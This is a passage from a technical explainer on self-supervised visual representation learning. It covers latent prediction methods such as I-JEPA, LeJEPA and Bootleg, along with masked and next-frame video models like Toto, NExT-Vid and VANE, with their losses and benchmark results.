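If $B_i$ is the set of patches in target block $i$, $s_j$ the target vector for patch $j$ and $\hat{s}_j$ the prediction, the loss over the $M = 4$ blocks is

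$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j \in B_i} \lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j \rVert^2 .$$

Gradient descent trains the context encoder and the predictor. The target encoder's weights are a moving average of the context encoder's, as with DINO's teacher.

Assran and colleagues trained a ViT-L to predict either features or pixels, then fitted a linear probe with 1% of the ImageNet labels. Predicting features gave 66.9% accuracy after 500 epochs, while predicting pixels gave 40.7% after 800. They also trained a separate image generator to turn the predictor's output into pictures. The generated samples showed the same object parts in the same pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, but varied in fine detail and background. The predictor's output therefore lacked much of the detail that latent prediction is meant to leave out.

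The 26-point gap probably overstates the advantage, since linear probes understate the quality of encoders trained with pixels. Lowe and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a ViT-S with all the labels, using a training recipe designed for latent prediction. Predicting final-layer features beat predicting pixels by 3.8 points with a linear probe and 1.9 with an attentive one.

I-JEPA also trains quickly. Computing the targets makes each step about 7% slower than in MAE, but Assran and colleagues needed only about a fifth as many steps. Their ViT-H/14 reached 79.3% with a linear probe after 300 epochs, compared with 77.2% for an MAE of the same size after 1,600 epochs.

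The method is much more sensitive than MAE to the shape of the mask. With 1% of the labels, a ViT-B scored 54.2% with the four-block scheme, 20.2% with one large target block and 17.6% with randomly scattered target patches. Scattered masks work well for pixels but fail here because neighbouring patches have very similar features, especially in the deep layers. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the network takes a shortcut by inferring a hidden patch's features from the visible patch beside it.

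### Why a constant encoder would win

Suppose both encoders output the same vector $c$ for every patch of every image. Every target $s_j$ is then $c$, so the predictor can reach zero loss by always outputting $c$, even though the encoders' outputs contain no information about the image. This can't happen with a pixel loss, because the targets come directly from the image and don't depend on an encoder.

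Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call this complete collapse and distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which the features still vary but only along a few of the available directions.

I-JEPA's protection is a stop-gradient combined with the moving average. Write $f_\theta$ for the context encoder, $f_{\bar\theta}$ for the target encoder and $g_\phi$ for the predictor. For a visible part $x$ and a hidden part $y$, training minimises

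$$\lVert g_\phi(f_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(f_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert^2 ,$$

where sg tells the training program to treat the target as a fixed number. Gradient descent can then move predictions towards the targets, but it cannot directly move the targets towards something easier to predict. The target encoder changes only through the slow average.

These methods make training less likely to reach the constant solution, but that solution still has zero loss, and the methods can fail. When Lowe and colleagues trained a ViT-S for 1,200 epochs to predict only the final layer, its k-NN accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs, and the effective number of dimensions in its features collapsed. A falling loss is also a poor guide to feature quality when the targets are changing.

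DINO adds centring and sharpening, which act on probability distributions over learned categories called prototypes. Later methods in the family replace centring's running average with the Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure, which rescales a batch of outputs together so that the prototypes get roughly equal use.

### Prescribing how the features should be distributed

A more direct approach adds a term to the loss that penalises collapsed features. VICReg, from 2021, penalises any feature whose variance across images falls too low and any pair of features that vary together. Balestriero and LeCun wanted a stricter rule with a theoretical justification, and proved that when the later tasks are unknown, the worst-case error of simple probes is lowest if the features follow an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction.

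Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is expensive, so their penalty, SIGReg, checks it one line at a time. It projects the $N$ feature vectors $z_n$ of a batch onto random directions $a$ and tests whether each set of projections looks like a standard bell curve. The test compares characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by its frequencies:

$$T(a) = N\int \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,i t\, a^\top z_n} - e^{-t^2/2} \right|^2 w(t)\,dt ,$$

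where $w(t)$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite. If the encoder has collapsed, all the projections fall on one point and the first term has size 1 at every $t$, while the bell curve's term shrinks towards zero. The penalty is then large. SIGReg averages $T(a)$ over the directions, typically about a thousand, and draws new ones at each step. A cruder test that checks only the mean and spread of the projections would turn the method into VICReg.

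LeJEPA minimises $(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}$, with a suggested $\lambda$ of 0.05. It needs no stop-gradient, predictor or target encoder, although averaging the weights still helps ViTs slightly. A ViT-H/14 reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe, close to I-JEPA's result. The training loss tracked accuracy well, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Despite LeJEPA's name, its prediction loss pulls together the features of several crops of one image and doesn't involve hidden patches, so its results aren't direct evidence about masking.

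Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested whether SIGReg rules out dimensional collapse. They confined batches of 256 vectors with 64 dimensions to a smaller subspace and adjusted the vectors to minimise the penalty. SIGReg accepted every batch that used only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used 32. Projecting onto more directions did not help SIGReg detect the collapse, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 did. Features from actual LeJEPA training were also far from isotropic.

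They argue that the Gaussian target is a mistake. If the views of image $i$ have length $\rho_i$ and their directions disagree by $D_i$, the prediction loss is proportional to $\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$. Giving short vectors to ambiguous images, whose views disagree most, therefore lowers the loss. But length and direction are independent in an isotropic Gaussian, so the two parts of LeJEPA's loss conflict.

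Their replacement, PolarReg, constrains the lengths and the angles separately and lets them depend on each other. After 100 epochs on ImageNet-1K, a ViT-L/14 reached 77.2%, compared with 75.6% for LeJEPA. With a ViT-B and 400 epochs, however, PolarReg scored 76.7%, while DINO scored 78.2% and iBOT 79.8%. Explicit penalties are easier to analyse than moving averages, but they have not yet produced better features.

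### Bootleg and the hidden layers

Lowe and colleagues kept the moving average but changed the target. Their method, Bootleg, published in March 2026, predicts the outputs of several layers of the target encoder at once. For a 12-block ViT, it takes each hidden patch's vectors after blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12, standardises each one and joins them into a single long target. The early layers' outputs stay close to the pixels, which ties the target to the image, while the late layers' outputs are more abstract.

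They compared it with other encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1K. All the encoders in the table are ViT-B/16. The first two result columns give ImageNet accuracy with frozen features, and the last gives ADE20K segmentation scores with a linear layer.

| Encoder | Crops compared | Target for hidden patches | Linear probe | Attentive probe | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | no | pixels | 67.2 | 76.0 | 24.7 |
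| data2vec 2.0 | no | average of late layers | 62.2 | 73.7 | 22.5 |
| I-JEPA | no | final layer | 67.0 | 72.4 | 19.3 |
| Bootleg | no | four layers | 76.7 | 79.2 | 30.9 |
| DINO | yes | none | 77.5 | 77.7 | 27.1 |
| iBOT | yes | final layer | 78.8 | 79.2 | 32.6 |

I-JEPA does no better than MAE in this comparison, contrary to the original results. No official ViT-B was available, so Lowe and colleagues trained their own I-JEPA, which scored several points below the published 72.9%. Bootleg beats their version by about ten points and the published figure by about four.

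The new targets account for only part of Bootleg's improvement over I-JEPA. Bootleg also fixes five bugs in I-JEPA's masking code, adds a class token and changes the predictor. In a ViT-S trained for 300 epochs, changing only I-JEPA's targets raised attentive-probe accuracy from 62.3% to 69.3%, and changing only the masking raised it to 68.2%. The complete recipe reached 74.4%.

How the layers are combined matters as much as which layers are used. With the rest of Bootleg unchanged, joining four layers gave a linear-probe accuracy of 67.8%, while averaging them gave 57.2%, barely above the 56.7% for the final layer alone. Averaging the last ten layers, as data2vec does, gave 44.1%. Averaging presumably blurs the different levels of detail that make several layers worth predicting.

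Bootleg kept improving over 1,200 epochs, while the final-layer version declined. The extra targets make training steadier, but they don't replace the moving average, since Bootleg still collapsed when Lowe and colleagues removed it.

### Joining masks to views: iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3

iBOT, from 2021, adds latent prediction to DINO. The student receives a large crop with some patches masked, the teacher receives the same crop complete, and both output a distribution over prototypes for every patch. If $q_i^t$ and $q_i^s$ are the teacher's and student's distributions at hidden patch $i$, the added loss is the cross-entropy

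$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} q_i^{t\,\top} \log q_i^s ,$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden patches. DINO's loss on the class token, which compares different crops, stays in place. DINOv2 and DINOv3 keep both parts. According to Siméoni and colleagues, DINOv3's main training phase minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}}$, whose last term spreads the features of a batch evenly through the space.

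When large models train for a long time, each patch's features lose detail and grow more like the class token's. ImageNet accuracy keeps rising, but segmentation gets worse because the patches no longer differ enough to show the boundaries between objects.

Gram anchoring, which Siméoni and colleagues introduced with DINOv3, repairs this. The Gram matrix of an image lists how similar each patch's features are to every other patch's. A second training phase adds a loss that pulls the student's matrix towards that of an earlier checkpoint, saved while the patch features were still good. The features can still change as long as the pattern of similarities is preserved. *HERO* (2026) applies the method to microscope images of tissue, using a checkpoint from step 200,000 as the anchor. The anchor processes each crop at a higher resolution and without colour changes, and the second phase lasts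 only 20,000 steps.

### What masking adds, and what the views add

iBOT is DINO plus masking, so comparing the two shows the effect of masking. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained both at four sizes from ViT-S to ViT-H, with identical settings within each size. Masking improved classification, segmentation and object detection at every size, but it more often hurt tasks that depend on fine local differences, such as recognising altered copies of a picture.

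They then tested the frozen features for two kinds of local information: how well a linear model could recover a patch's colours, edges and texture, and whether patches from a crop could be matched to their place in the full image. In the ViT-S and ViT-B, masking left colours, edges and texture largely recoverable but substantially weakened matching. In the ViT-L and ViT-H, matching held steady or improved, but colour and texture became harder to recover from the last layer.

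Gram anchoring did not reliably restore both matching and appearance information. When Weng and colleagues used a DINO model without masking as the anchor, matching improved in a ViT-B. In a ViT-L, appearance information improved instead, and matching did not improve consistently.

The views contribute more to recognition than masking does. In the table above, DINO hides no patches but beats I-JEPA by 10 points with a linear probe, and adding masking to DINO brings only 1.3 more. Masking helps segmentation more, adding 5.5 points. The number and type of crops also matter. In Balestriero and LeCun's tests of LeJEPA, a ViT-L with one large crop per image went from 53.1% to 69.0% as the total number of crops rose from four to ten. With two large crops, it scored at least 72% across that range.

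Using views also has drawbacks. Training has to process every crop, and Assran and colleagues found that training a ViT-H with I-JEPA took less computation than training the smaller ViT-S with iBOT. An encoder trained to ignore differences between crops may also discard information about geometry. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, a linear probe for distance scored 72.4% on I-JEPA, 62.8% on iBOT and 53.4% on DINO. The encoders differed in size, but data2vec, which uses no such views, scored 71.3% with the same ViT-L design as iBOT.

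Bootleg doesn't compare crops, yet it matches iBOT under an attentive probe and trails it by only 2.1 points under a linear probe. Part of the advantage that researchers had credited to multiple views may therefore have come from the weak targets that masked methods were using.

### Hiding the boundaries

Random masking selects patches regardless of their content, so it is as likely to hide a patch of clear sky, which is easy to infer from its neighbours, as a harder one where a roof meets the sky. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also masks patches that contain boundaries. The teacher predicts line segments along the edges of objects, and a statistical test discards segments that could have arisen by chance. The method then adds every patch that a remaining segment crosses to the usual random mask. For those patches, the student predicts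 the segment's geometry (its distance and direction from each point) as well as the usual iBOT target.

They tested the pieces separately on a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

| Training | ImageNet k-NN | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|
| DINO and iBOT losses, random mask | 81.6 | 0.474 |
| Boundaries hidden, usual target only | 81.4 | 0.481 |
| Boundaries hidden, geometric target only | 81.8 | 0.446 |
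| Boundaries hidden, both targets | 82.0 | 0.443 |

Hiding the boundaries did not help by itself. Depth estimation improved because the student had to predict the geometry, so the experiment is better evidence about targets than about masks. When the student predicted distances and angles as plain numbers, the targets drifted and collapsed. Fu and colleagues fixed this by sorting the values into bins, which turned the task into classification and let them apply centring and sharpening.

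### Several plausible answers

Predicting features instead of pixels removes some of the uncertainty about a hidden region, but not all of it. A masked area of pavement beside a parked car could contain a hydrant or a pedestrian, and these have different features. I-JEPA's predictor outputs only one prediction, and squared error pushes it towards an average of the possibilities, the same effect that makes pixel reconstructions blurry.

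Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, give the predictor an extra random input $z$, a vector of 128 numbers that can stand for one possibility among several. During training, a small network $q$ works out a distribution for $z$ from the context features $s_x$ and the true target features $s_y$. A second network $p$ has to guess that distribution from the context alone. With $g$ for the predictor, their model, S-JEPA, minimises

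$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\lVert s_y - g(s_x, z)\rVert^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s_x, s_y)\,\Vert\, p(z \mid s_x)\big) .$$

The second term measures how much the two distributions differ. Without it, $z$ could contain the answer the predictor is meant to produce. After training, samples from $p$ give different completions of the same image. These completions varied about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in regions like sky or grass.

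Linear-probe accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 73.5% with a ViT-B and from 77.5% to 78.3% with a ViT-L, each from a single training run. But on iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of plant and animal species, the ViT-L's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 44.3%. The spread of the samples only weakly predicts where the model is wrong. Within an image, its rank correlation with the actual error averaged 0.16. S-JEPA keeps the moving-average target encoder because its new term limits what $z$ can carry but does not stop the encoder from collapsing.

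A simpler idea is to add noise to the positions in the mask tokens. Qiu, Zhu and Chen (2025) did this in *Improving Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture with Diffusion Noise* and gained 0.4 points over their I-JEPA baseline, but only when they used both of their additional losses.

### The case for keeping pixels

The main argument for reconstruction is that training cannot change a pixel. Balestriero and LeCun, who favour latent prediction, grant that reconstruction resists collapse, since the features have to hold enough information to recover the input. Lowe and colleagues gave MAE a moving-average copy of itself and trained it to predict the copy's hidden layers. The model collapsed completely when the targets came from the fourth block or deeper. Training it to predict pixels too prevented the collapse, but the features were no better than those learned from pixels alone. Switching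 from scattered masks to large blocks also stabilised training, and the hidden layers then made better targets than pixels.

Defenders of pixel prediction object that latent prediction works only with the right supporting techniques, which build in human judgements about what to ignore. Random colour changes, for example, teach an encoder that colour matters little, which suits recognising dog breeds but not grading fruit. Assran and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that compare views of an image. Their model, I-JEPA, avoids such alterations, but its accuracy depends heavily on the mask shape they chose.

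Pixel reconstruction involves choices too. Normalising each patch discards its brightness, and squared error weights every pixel equally, whether it shows grass or an eye. But a pixel loss at least penalises the network for whatever it leaves out, whereas a learned target can drop information that a later task needs. On tests involving counting and spatial reasoning, mostly in synthetic images, Lowe and colleagues' ViT-L encoders averaged 45.4% with MAE, 41.5% with Bootleg and 38.0% with I-JEPA. Pixio's lead over DINOv3 in depth estimation may partly have the same cause.

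## What can a network learn by predicting the next frame of a video?

Next-frame prediction hides the future from a network instead of part of an image, so in principle it needs no mask.

Suppose a clip shows a ball rolling behind a chair. To predict the next frames accurately, a network has to separate the ball from the floor, estimate its speed and keep track of it while it is out of sight. Researchers hoped that a network trained this way would learn features for objects and motion. In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) also assumed that networks that predict better learn better features, which later experiments only partly support.

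### Bouncing digits

*Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations using LSTMs* (Srivastava, Mansimov and Salakhutdinov, 2015) uses long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a video one frame at a time and keep a running summary. The first LSTM, the encoder, processes a clip, and its summary after the last frame is the clip's representation. A second LSTM predicts the following frames from this summary. In some versions, a third reconstructs the original clip.

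One network first trained on clips of two handwritten digits that drift across a small square, pass over each other and bounce off the edges. Given ten frames, it predicted the next ten, kept overlapping digits apart and got the bounces right. But when a clip contained only one digit, it tended to add a second, and it merged three digits into blobs. On patches of real video, its predictions were very blurry.

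"Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations using LSTMs" tested whether pretraining on video improves action recognition. The model's input was features from a network trained on ImageNet labels instead of pixels, so this test was not label-free. The model was pretrained on 300 hours of YouTube video, then fine-tuned on UCF-101, a dataset of 101 human actions. Pretraining raised accuracy from 29.6% to 34.3% with one labelled video per class, and from 74.5% to 75.8% with the full training set of about 9,500 videos.

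The network gained more from learning to reconstruct past frames than from learning to predict future ones. With ten labelled videos per class, it scored 63.7% without pretraining, 64.9% after learning to predict future frames, 66.2% after learning to reconstruct past frames, and 67.0% after learning both. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a future predictor tends to discard information about most of the clip, because the next frames depend mainly on the last few.

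### Why predictions come out grey

The future is often uncertain, and squared error again favours an average of the possibilities. Take a single pixel that is equally likely to become black (0) or white (1). If the network predicts the value $p$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 = \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} .$$

If a pixel in the next frame is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting $p = 0.5$, a grey that never occurs. Predicting black or white would be right half the time, but its expected error is 0.5, twice that of grey. Across a whole frame, this produces the same blur as in image reconstruction, and the blur gets worse as the network predicts further into the future.

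Mathieu and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to train with absolute error. In this example, the expected absolute error is ½ for every prediction between black and white, so grey has no advantage. If one outcome is even slightly more likely, predicting that outcome gives the lowest expected error. Another remedy was a gradient loss, which penalises soft edges by comparing the differences between neighbouring pixels in the predicted frame with those in the true frame.

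The third was adversarial training. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real clips from clips whose last frame the predictor generated. The predictor learns to generate frames that the discriminator classifies as real, while staying close to the true frame. When a pixel could turn out either black or white, the discriminator can detect a grey prediction as generated but would classify either black or white as real.

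The predictors' scores on 378 test clips from UCF-101 are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. Higher is better, and an increase of ten decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

| Method | Moving areas | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 27.6 | 20.1 |
| Absolute error | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Absolute error and gradient loss | 29.4 | 23.9 |
| Adversarial and gradient losses | 31.5 | 27.2 |
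| The same, fine-tuned on UCF-101 | 32.0 | 29.6 |
| Copying the last frame | 28.6 | 30.0 |

All the remedies helped. Squared-error training scored worst, even though the measure is based on squared error. But Mathieu and colleagues did not test the features on any other task, so their results do not show whether sharper predictions make better features.

### Copying the last frame

Repeating the last frame scored better on whole frames than every trained network in Mathieu and colleagues' table, because most of the picture in a typical UCF-101 clip stays still. They therefore considered the whole-frame scores uninformative and focused on moving areas. Even in those areas, repeating the last frame beat the network trained with squared error.

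This redundancy is a more serious problem during training, because a network can greatly reduce its loss by copying the previous frame, without recognising anything in the picture. Srivastava and colleagues argued that a decoder with access to the previous frame would rely on its similarity to the next one. The remaining errors, which require longer memory to correct, would be subtle and provide only a weak training signal.

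How well copying the last frame predicts the next one depends on the video. In *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016) trained a network called PredNet on computer-generated faces rotating at a constant speed. Copying the last frame gave a mean squared error of 0.125, about eight times PredNet's 0.0152. PredNet's design comes from predictive coding, a theory of how the brain works. Each layer predicts its own next input and passes only the errors to the layer above.

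A linear classifier trained to recognise 25 new faces did better on unfamiliar orientations when it used PredNet's features than when it used those of either of two autoencoders trained on the same frames one at a time. This was true both with one labelled view of each face and with 40. The result suggests that motion helped, although the networks also differed in design.

More accurate predictions do not always come with better features. A PredNet trained to reduce the errors in all its layers predicted pixels slightly less accurately than one trained to reduce only the errors in its bottom layer, but its features were better for recognising faces.

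### Recognising the future without drawing it

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which trains a model to identify the features of future data rather than generate the data itself. An encoder turns the input at each time step $t$ into features $z_t$, and a second network summarises the features so far in a context vector $c_t$. The model then has to pick out the true features $k$ steps ahead from $N$ candidates, most of them taken from other places or other recordings.

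CPC scores each candidate $z_j$ by $z_j^\top W_k c_t$, where $W_k$ is a separate matrix learned for each distance $k$. SimCLR later used a loss of the same form, but with cosine similarity as the score. The wrong candidates discourage collapse, because if the encoder gave the same output for everything, all $N$ candidates would score equally and the loss would be $\log N$, no better than chance.

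Like latent prediction, CPC also lets the model ignore details it cannot predict.

CPC predicts several steps ahead because distant moments share less local detail, which makes copying less useful. The clearest evidence comes from speech, with steps of 10 milliseconds. After pretraining, a linear probe was tested on identifying which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. When CPC predicted up to two steps ahead, the probe scored 28.5%, barely above the 27.6% of an untrained network. It scored 57.6% with four steps and 64.6% with twelve, and sixteen steps brought no further gain.

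CPC's image experiments used still photographs, and the model predicted the lower rows of patches from the upper ones. The speech results are therefore only indirect evidence about predicting video frames.

### Toto treats video like text

Large language models learn by predicting the next token of a text. In *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same method to video with a family of models called Toto.

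Each frame is shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. The DALL-E tokenizer, which BEiT also used, then turns it into a 16-by-16 grid of codes, giving 256 discrete tokens. Sixteen frames make a sequence of 4,096 tokens, read left to right and top to bottom within each frame. A transformer, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, predicts each token $x_i$ from the ones before it and minimises

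$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) .$$

This loss handles uncertainty well. If a patch is equally likely to become black or white, Toto can give the code for each outcome a probability of one half without blending the two. But Toto predicts each frame one token at a time. When it predicts the last token, it already has the other 255 tokens of that frame, so much of the task is to continue a partly visible picture.

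The largest Toto model has 1.1 billion parameters. Rajasegaran and colleagues trained on about 1 trillion tokens, with about 60% of each batch from instructional videos, 20% from other videos and 20% from ImageNet images. They joined 16 unrelated images into each image sequence, so copying from the previous image did not help. With this mix, Toto went through its 13.9 million ImageNet images more than 50 times but saw less than a quarter of the instructional video. Its ImageNet score therefore does not measure what a network can learn from video alone.

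Toto has no separate encoder, so the researchers probed every layer. For recognising images and actions and tracking objects, the best features came from about halfway through the network. They suggest that the first half compresses the input into more abstract features, while the second half turns those features back into tokens. The final layers did about as well as the middle ones only on some robot tasks.

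With an attentive probe, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 64.7% for the smallest model to 75.3% for the largest. The largest model trailed an MAE with 632 million parameters, which the paper lists at 80.9%. On Kinetics-400, the largest model scored 74.4%, compared with 79.8% for VideoMAE, a smaller masked video model.

Toto did better on a task more like finding the ball behind the chair. In CATER, a set of computer-generated clips, the model has to identify which cell of a 6-by-6 grid contains a target that other objects can cover or hide. After fine-tuning, the 280-million-parameter Toto was right in 62.8% of 16-frame tests, compared with 55.2% for a network trained specifically for this task.

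### How Toto improves with compute

Rajasegaran and colleagues trained six models, from 15 million to 1.9 billion parameters, and fitted a power law to the prediction loss $L$ as a function of training compute $C$. They set it beside the one for OpenAI's language model GPT-3:

$$L_{\text{Toto}}(C) = 7.32\,C^{-0.0378}, \qquad L_{\text{GPT-3}}(C) = 2.57\,C^{-0.048} .$$

The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls. With ten times the compute, Toto's loss drops by about 8% and GPT-3's by about 10%. This difference compounds, so if the curves continued unchanged, halving the loss would take about 90 million times the compute for Toto and about 2 million times for GPT-3. Rajasegaran and colleagues caution that the two laws aren't directly comparable. The models predict different kinds of tokens, and a lower prediction loss does not guarantee better features.

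Rajasegaran and colleagues also measured the loss at each position in Kinetics clips. It was high throughout the first frame and lower in later frames, which repeat much of the first. They conclude that these easy tokens hinder learning, but argue that some redundancy is essential because a network could not predict a video whose frames had nothing in common. They propose tokenizers that compress video more, so that each token carries more information.

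### NExT-Vid hides part of the past

*Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (Li, Jin and colleagues, December 2025) presents NExT-Vid, a model that masks the frames it predicts from to discourage copying. It also separates the encoder from the parts that make the prediction, so that the most useful features should come at the encoder's output instead of halfway through a larger network.

1. The program takes 16 frames at four frames per second and cuts them into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames. Each prediction step therefore covers two frames, or half a second.
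2. It hides blocks at the same places in every frame. Otherwise the network could often find a hidden patch in a neighbouring frame.
3. The encoder, a ViT, processes the visible blocks. Each block can attend to its own time step and earlier ones, but not to later ones.
4. A separate predictor starts with learned query tokens for the next time step. These gather information from the encoder's output without changing it, and become a vector $z$ for each block of the next step.
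5. An extra loss pulls these vectors towards the features that a moving-average copy of the encoder produces from the complete frames.
6. A decoder learns to generate the next frames from $z$. Its target is a compressed version of each frame, produced by an image autoencoder called VA-VAE.

The decoder uses flow matching, a way to train image generators by teaching them to turn noise into pictures gradually. Let $h_1$ be the compressed target frame and $h_0$ random noise. The program picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

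$$h_\tau = (1-\tau)\,h_0 + \tau\,h_1 .$$

The decoder $g$ receives the mixture, $\tau$ and $z$, and predicts the direction from the noise to the frame by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \lVert g(h_\tau, z, \tau) - (h_1 - h_0) \rVert^2 .$$

To generate a frame, the decoder starts from noise and takes many small steps in the predicted direction. At first the noise gives no information about which frame will result, so the direction points towards the average of the possible frames. After some steps, the mixture is closer to one possibility than the others, and the direction turns towards it. In the example of the black or white pixel, about half the starting points end near 0 and half near 1, so the result does not have to be grey even though the loss is a squared error.

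Pretraining only needs the loss, which sends a training signal back through $z$ to the encoder.

### From 31% to 75%

Li and colleagues tested their main choices in short runs, using attentive probes on frozen features. In the masking test, they used a simplified model without the extra loss from step 5.

| Model | Past frames masked | Decoder's target | ImageNet-1K | Something-Something-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
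| Simplified | no | VA-VAE | 31.0 | 14.7 |
| Simplified | yes | VA-VAE | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Full | yes | VA-VAE | 75.1 | 63.8 |
| Full | yes | pixels | 73.5 | 62.4 |
| Full | yes | features from SigLIP 2 | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| Full | yes | Cosmos video autoencoder | 71.7 | 54.8 |

Masking raised ImageNet accuracy by 44 points, far more than any change of target did. The most likely reason is that without a mask, the network could copy most of the next frame from earlier frames and had little need to learn informative features. The flow-matching decoder did not solve this problem, because it addresses uncertainty, not redundancy.

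Another test supports the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues let the noisy parts of the target exchange information within the decoder, the task became easier and the features became worse. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 72.6% on ImageNet and from 58.7% to 54.2% on Something-Something-v2.

But the masking result doesn't prove that plain frame prediction fails in general. The runs lasted 15,000 steps, about a ninth of the full schedule, and an unmasked model might have kept improving. The simplified model also lacked the loss that compares predicted features with those of the next frame, and that loss might have helped an unmasked model.

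The way NExT-Vid handles photographs probably enlarges the gap as well. ImageNet images make up a quarter of its training samples, and each one becomes a clip in which nothing moves. The network could predict the next frame of such a clip by copying the last one, but masking makes it fill in missing parts of the photograph, much as MAE does. Some of the ImageNet gain may therefore come from masked image prediction. This can't easily explain the 44-point gain on Something-Something-v2, where recognising an action depends on motion.

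Toto also shows that prediction without masks can produce useful features, since it reached 75.3% on ImageNet. But it predicted token by token and trained for much longer, and it was given unrelated photographs, which it could not predict by copying from one another.

The choice of target mattered less. Even raw pixels came within two points of VA-VAE on both tests, and only the Cosmos autoencoder did much worse on motion. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it reconstructs frames less precisely. Without the moving average, however, training became unstable and accuracy fell below 10% on both datasets.

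The largest NExT-Vid model, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 81.4% on ImageNet, 83.1% on Kinetics-400 and 69.5% on Something-Something-v2 after full training. It beat Toto by 6.1 points on ImageNet and 8.7 on Kinetics-400. V-JEPA 2, a masked video model of similar size, scored higher than NExT-Vid on ImageNet (84.6%) and Something-Something-v2 (75.3%). Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking prevents NExT-Vid from matching the efficiency of language-model training, in which every token provides both context and a target.

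### Predicting the next frame's features

In October 2026, a group including three of the NExT-Vid researchers presented a successor, VANE, in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026). VANE keeps the masked past and the separate predictor, but its main target is now the features that a frozen DINOv2 encoder produces for the next frame. Because DINOv2 stays fixed during training, the targets can't collapse. A small flow-matching decoder also reconstructs the pixels of each patch, which mainly helps segmentation.

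VANE also makes the task for photographs more useful. It turns each photograph into a sequence of three crops, usually two small ones and then a large one, and predicts only the parts of each new crop that were not in the earlier ones, so the network can't copy them.

Yao and colleagues compared targets by training a ViT-L for 50,000 steps.

| Target | Predicted at once | ImageNet-1K | Something-Something-v2 | ADE20K mIoU |
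|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | whole frame | 75.8 | 56.1 | 24.1 |
| Features from a moving-average copy | whole frame | 81.0 | 67.5 | 35.3 |
| Features from frozen DINOv2 | whole frame | 84.5 | 72.3 | 45.1 |
| Features from frozen DINOv2 | one token | 80.8 | 53.2 | 22.4 |

Feature targets have a much larger advantage over pixels here than in NExT-Vid's tests, possibly because NExT-Vid's extra loss already gave its pixel version a feature target. The last two rows also help explain Toto's weaker results. With the same target, predicting one token at a time lowered the score on Something-Something-v2 by 19 points. The network can predict many tokens from their neighbours in the same frame, so it has less need to learn about motion.

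The full VANE model, with 1 billion parameters, reached 87.5% on ImageNet and 75.9% on Something-Something-v2. It was also tested on predicting actions in kitchen videos one second ahead. Its top five predictions included the correct action 45.5% of the time, averaged over classes, compared with 39.7% for V-JEPA 2. Most of that gain came from identifying the object, where VANE led by 10.5 points, compared with 2.1 points for the verb. VANE learned to predict DINOv2's features, and the information about objects in those features may account for part of the improvement.

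Yao and colleagues also compared VANE with V-JEPA 2.1, which predicts hidden regions from frames both before and after them. With the same training data, encoder size and DINOv2 targets, VANE led by 1.8 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on Something-Something-v2. The lead seems to depend on the sequences of crops, though. When they kept next-frame prediction for video but used ordinary masking for photographs, VANE scored 81.0% on ImageNet and 69.3% on Something-Something-v2, below the 82.7% and 70.6% of the V-JEPA 2.1 model with the same targets.

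## How does masked prediction work on video?

Masked video models receive scattered pieces of a clip and fill in the rest. They don't have to predict forward in time, since they can usually use frames both before and after the gap. This is the masked autoencoder's task, but the network has many more chances to copy in video because most of what one frame shows also appears in the frames around it.

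### Blocks of space and time

Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), in *VideoMAE*, applied the masked autoencoder to video with few changes. Their model takes 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, skipping some frames in between so that the clip covers more time. It cuts them into blocks 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames deep, which gives

$$N = \frac{16}{2} \times \frac{224}{16} \times \frac{224}{16} = 8 \times 14 \times 14 = 1{,}568$$

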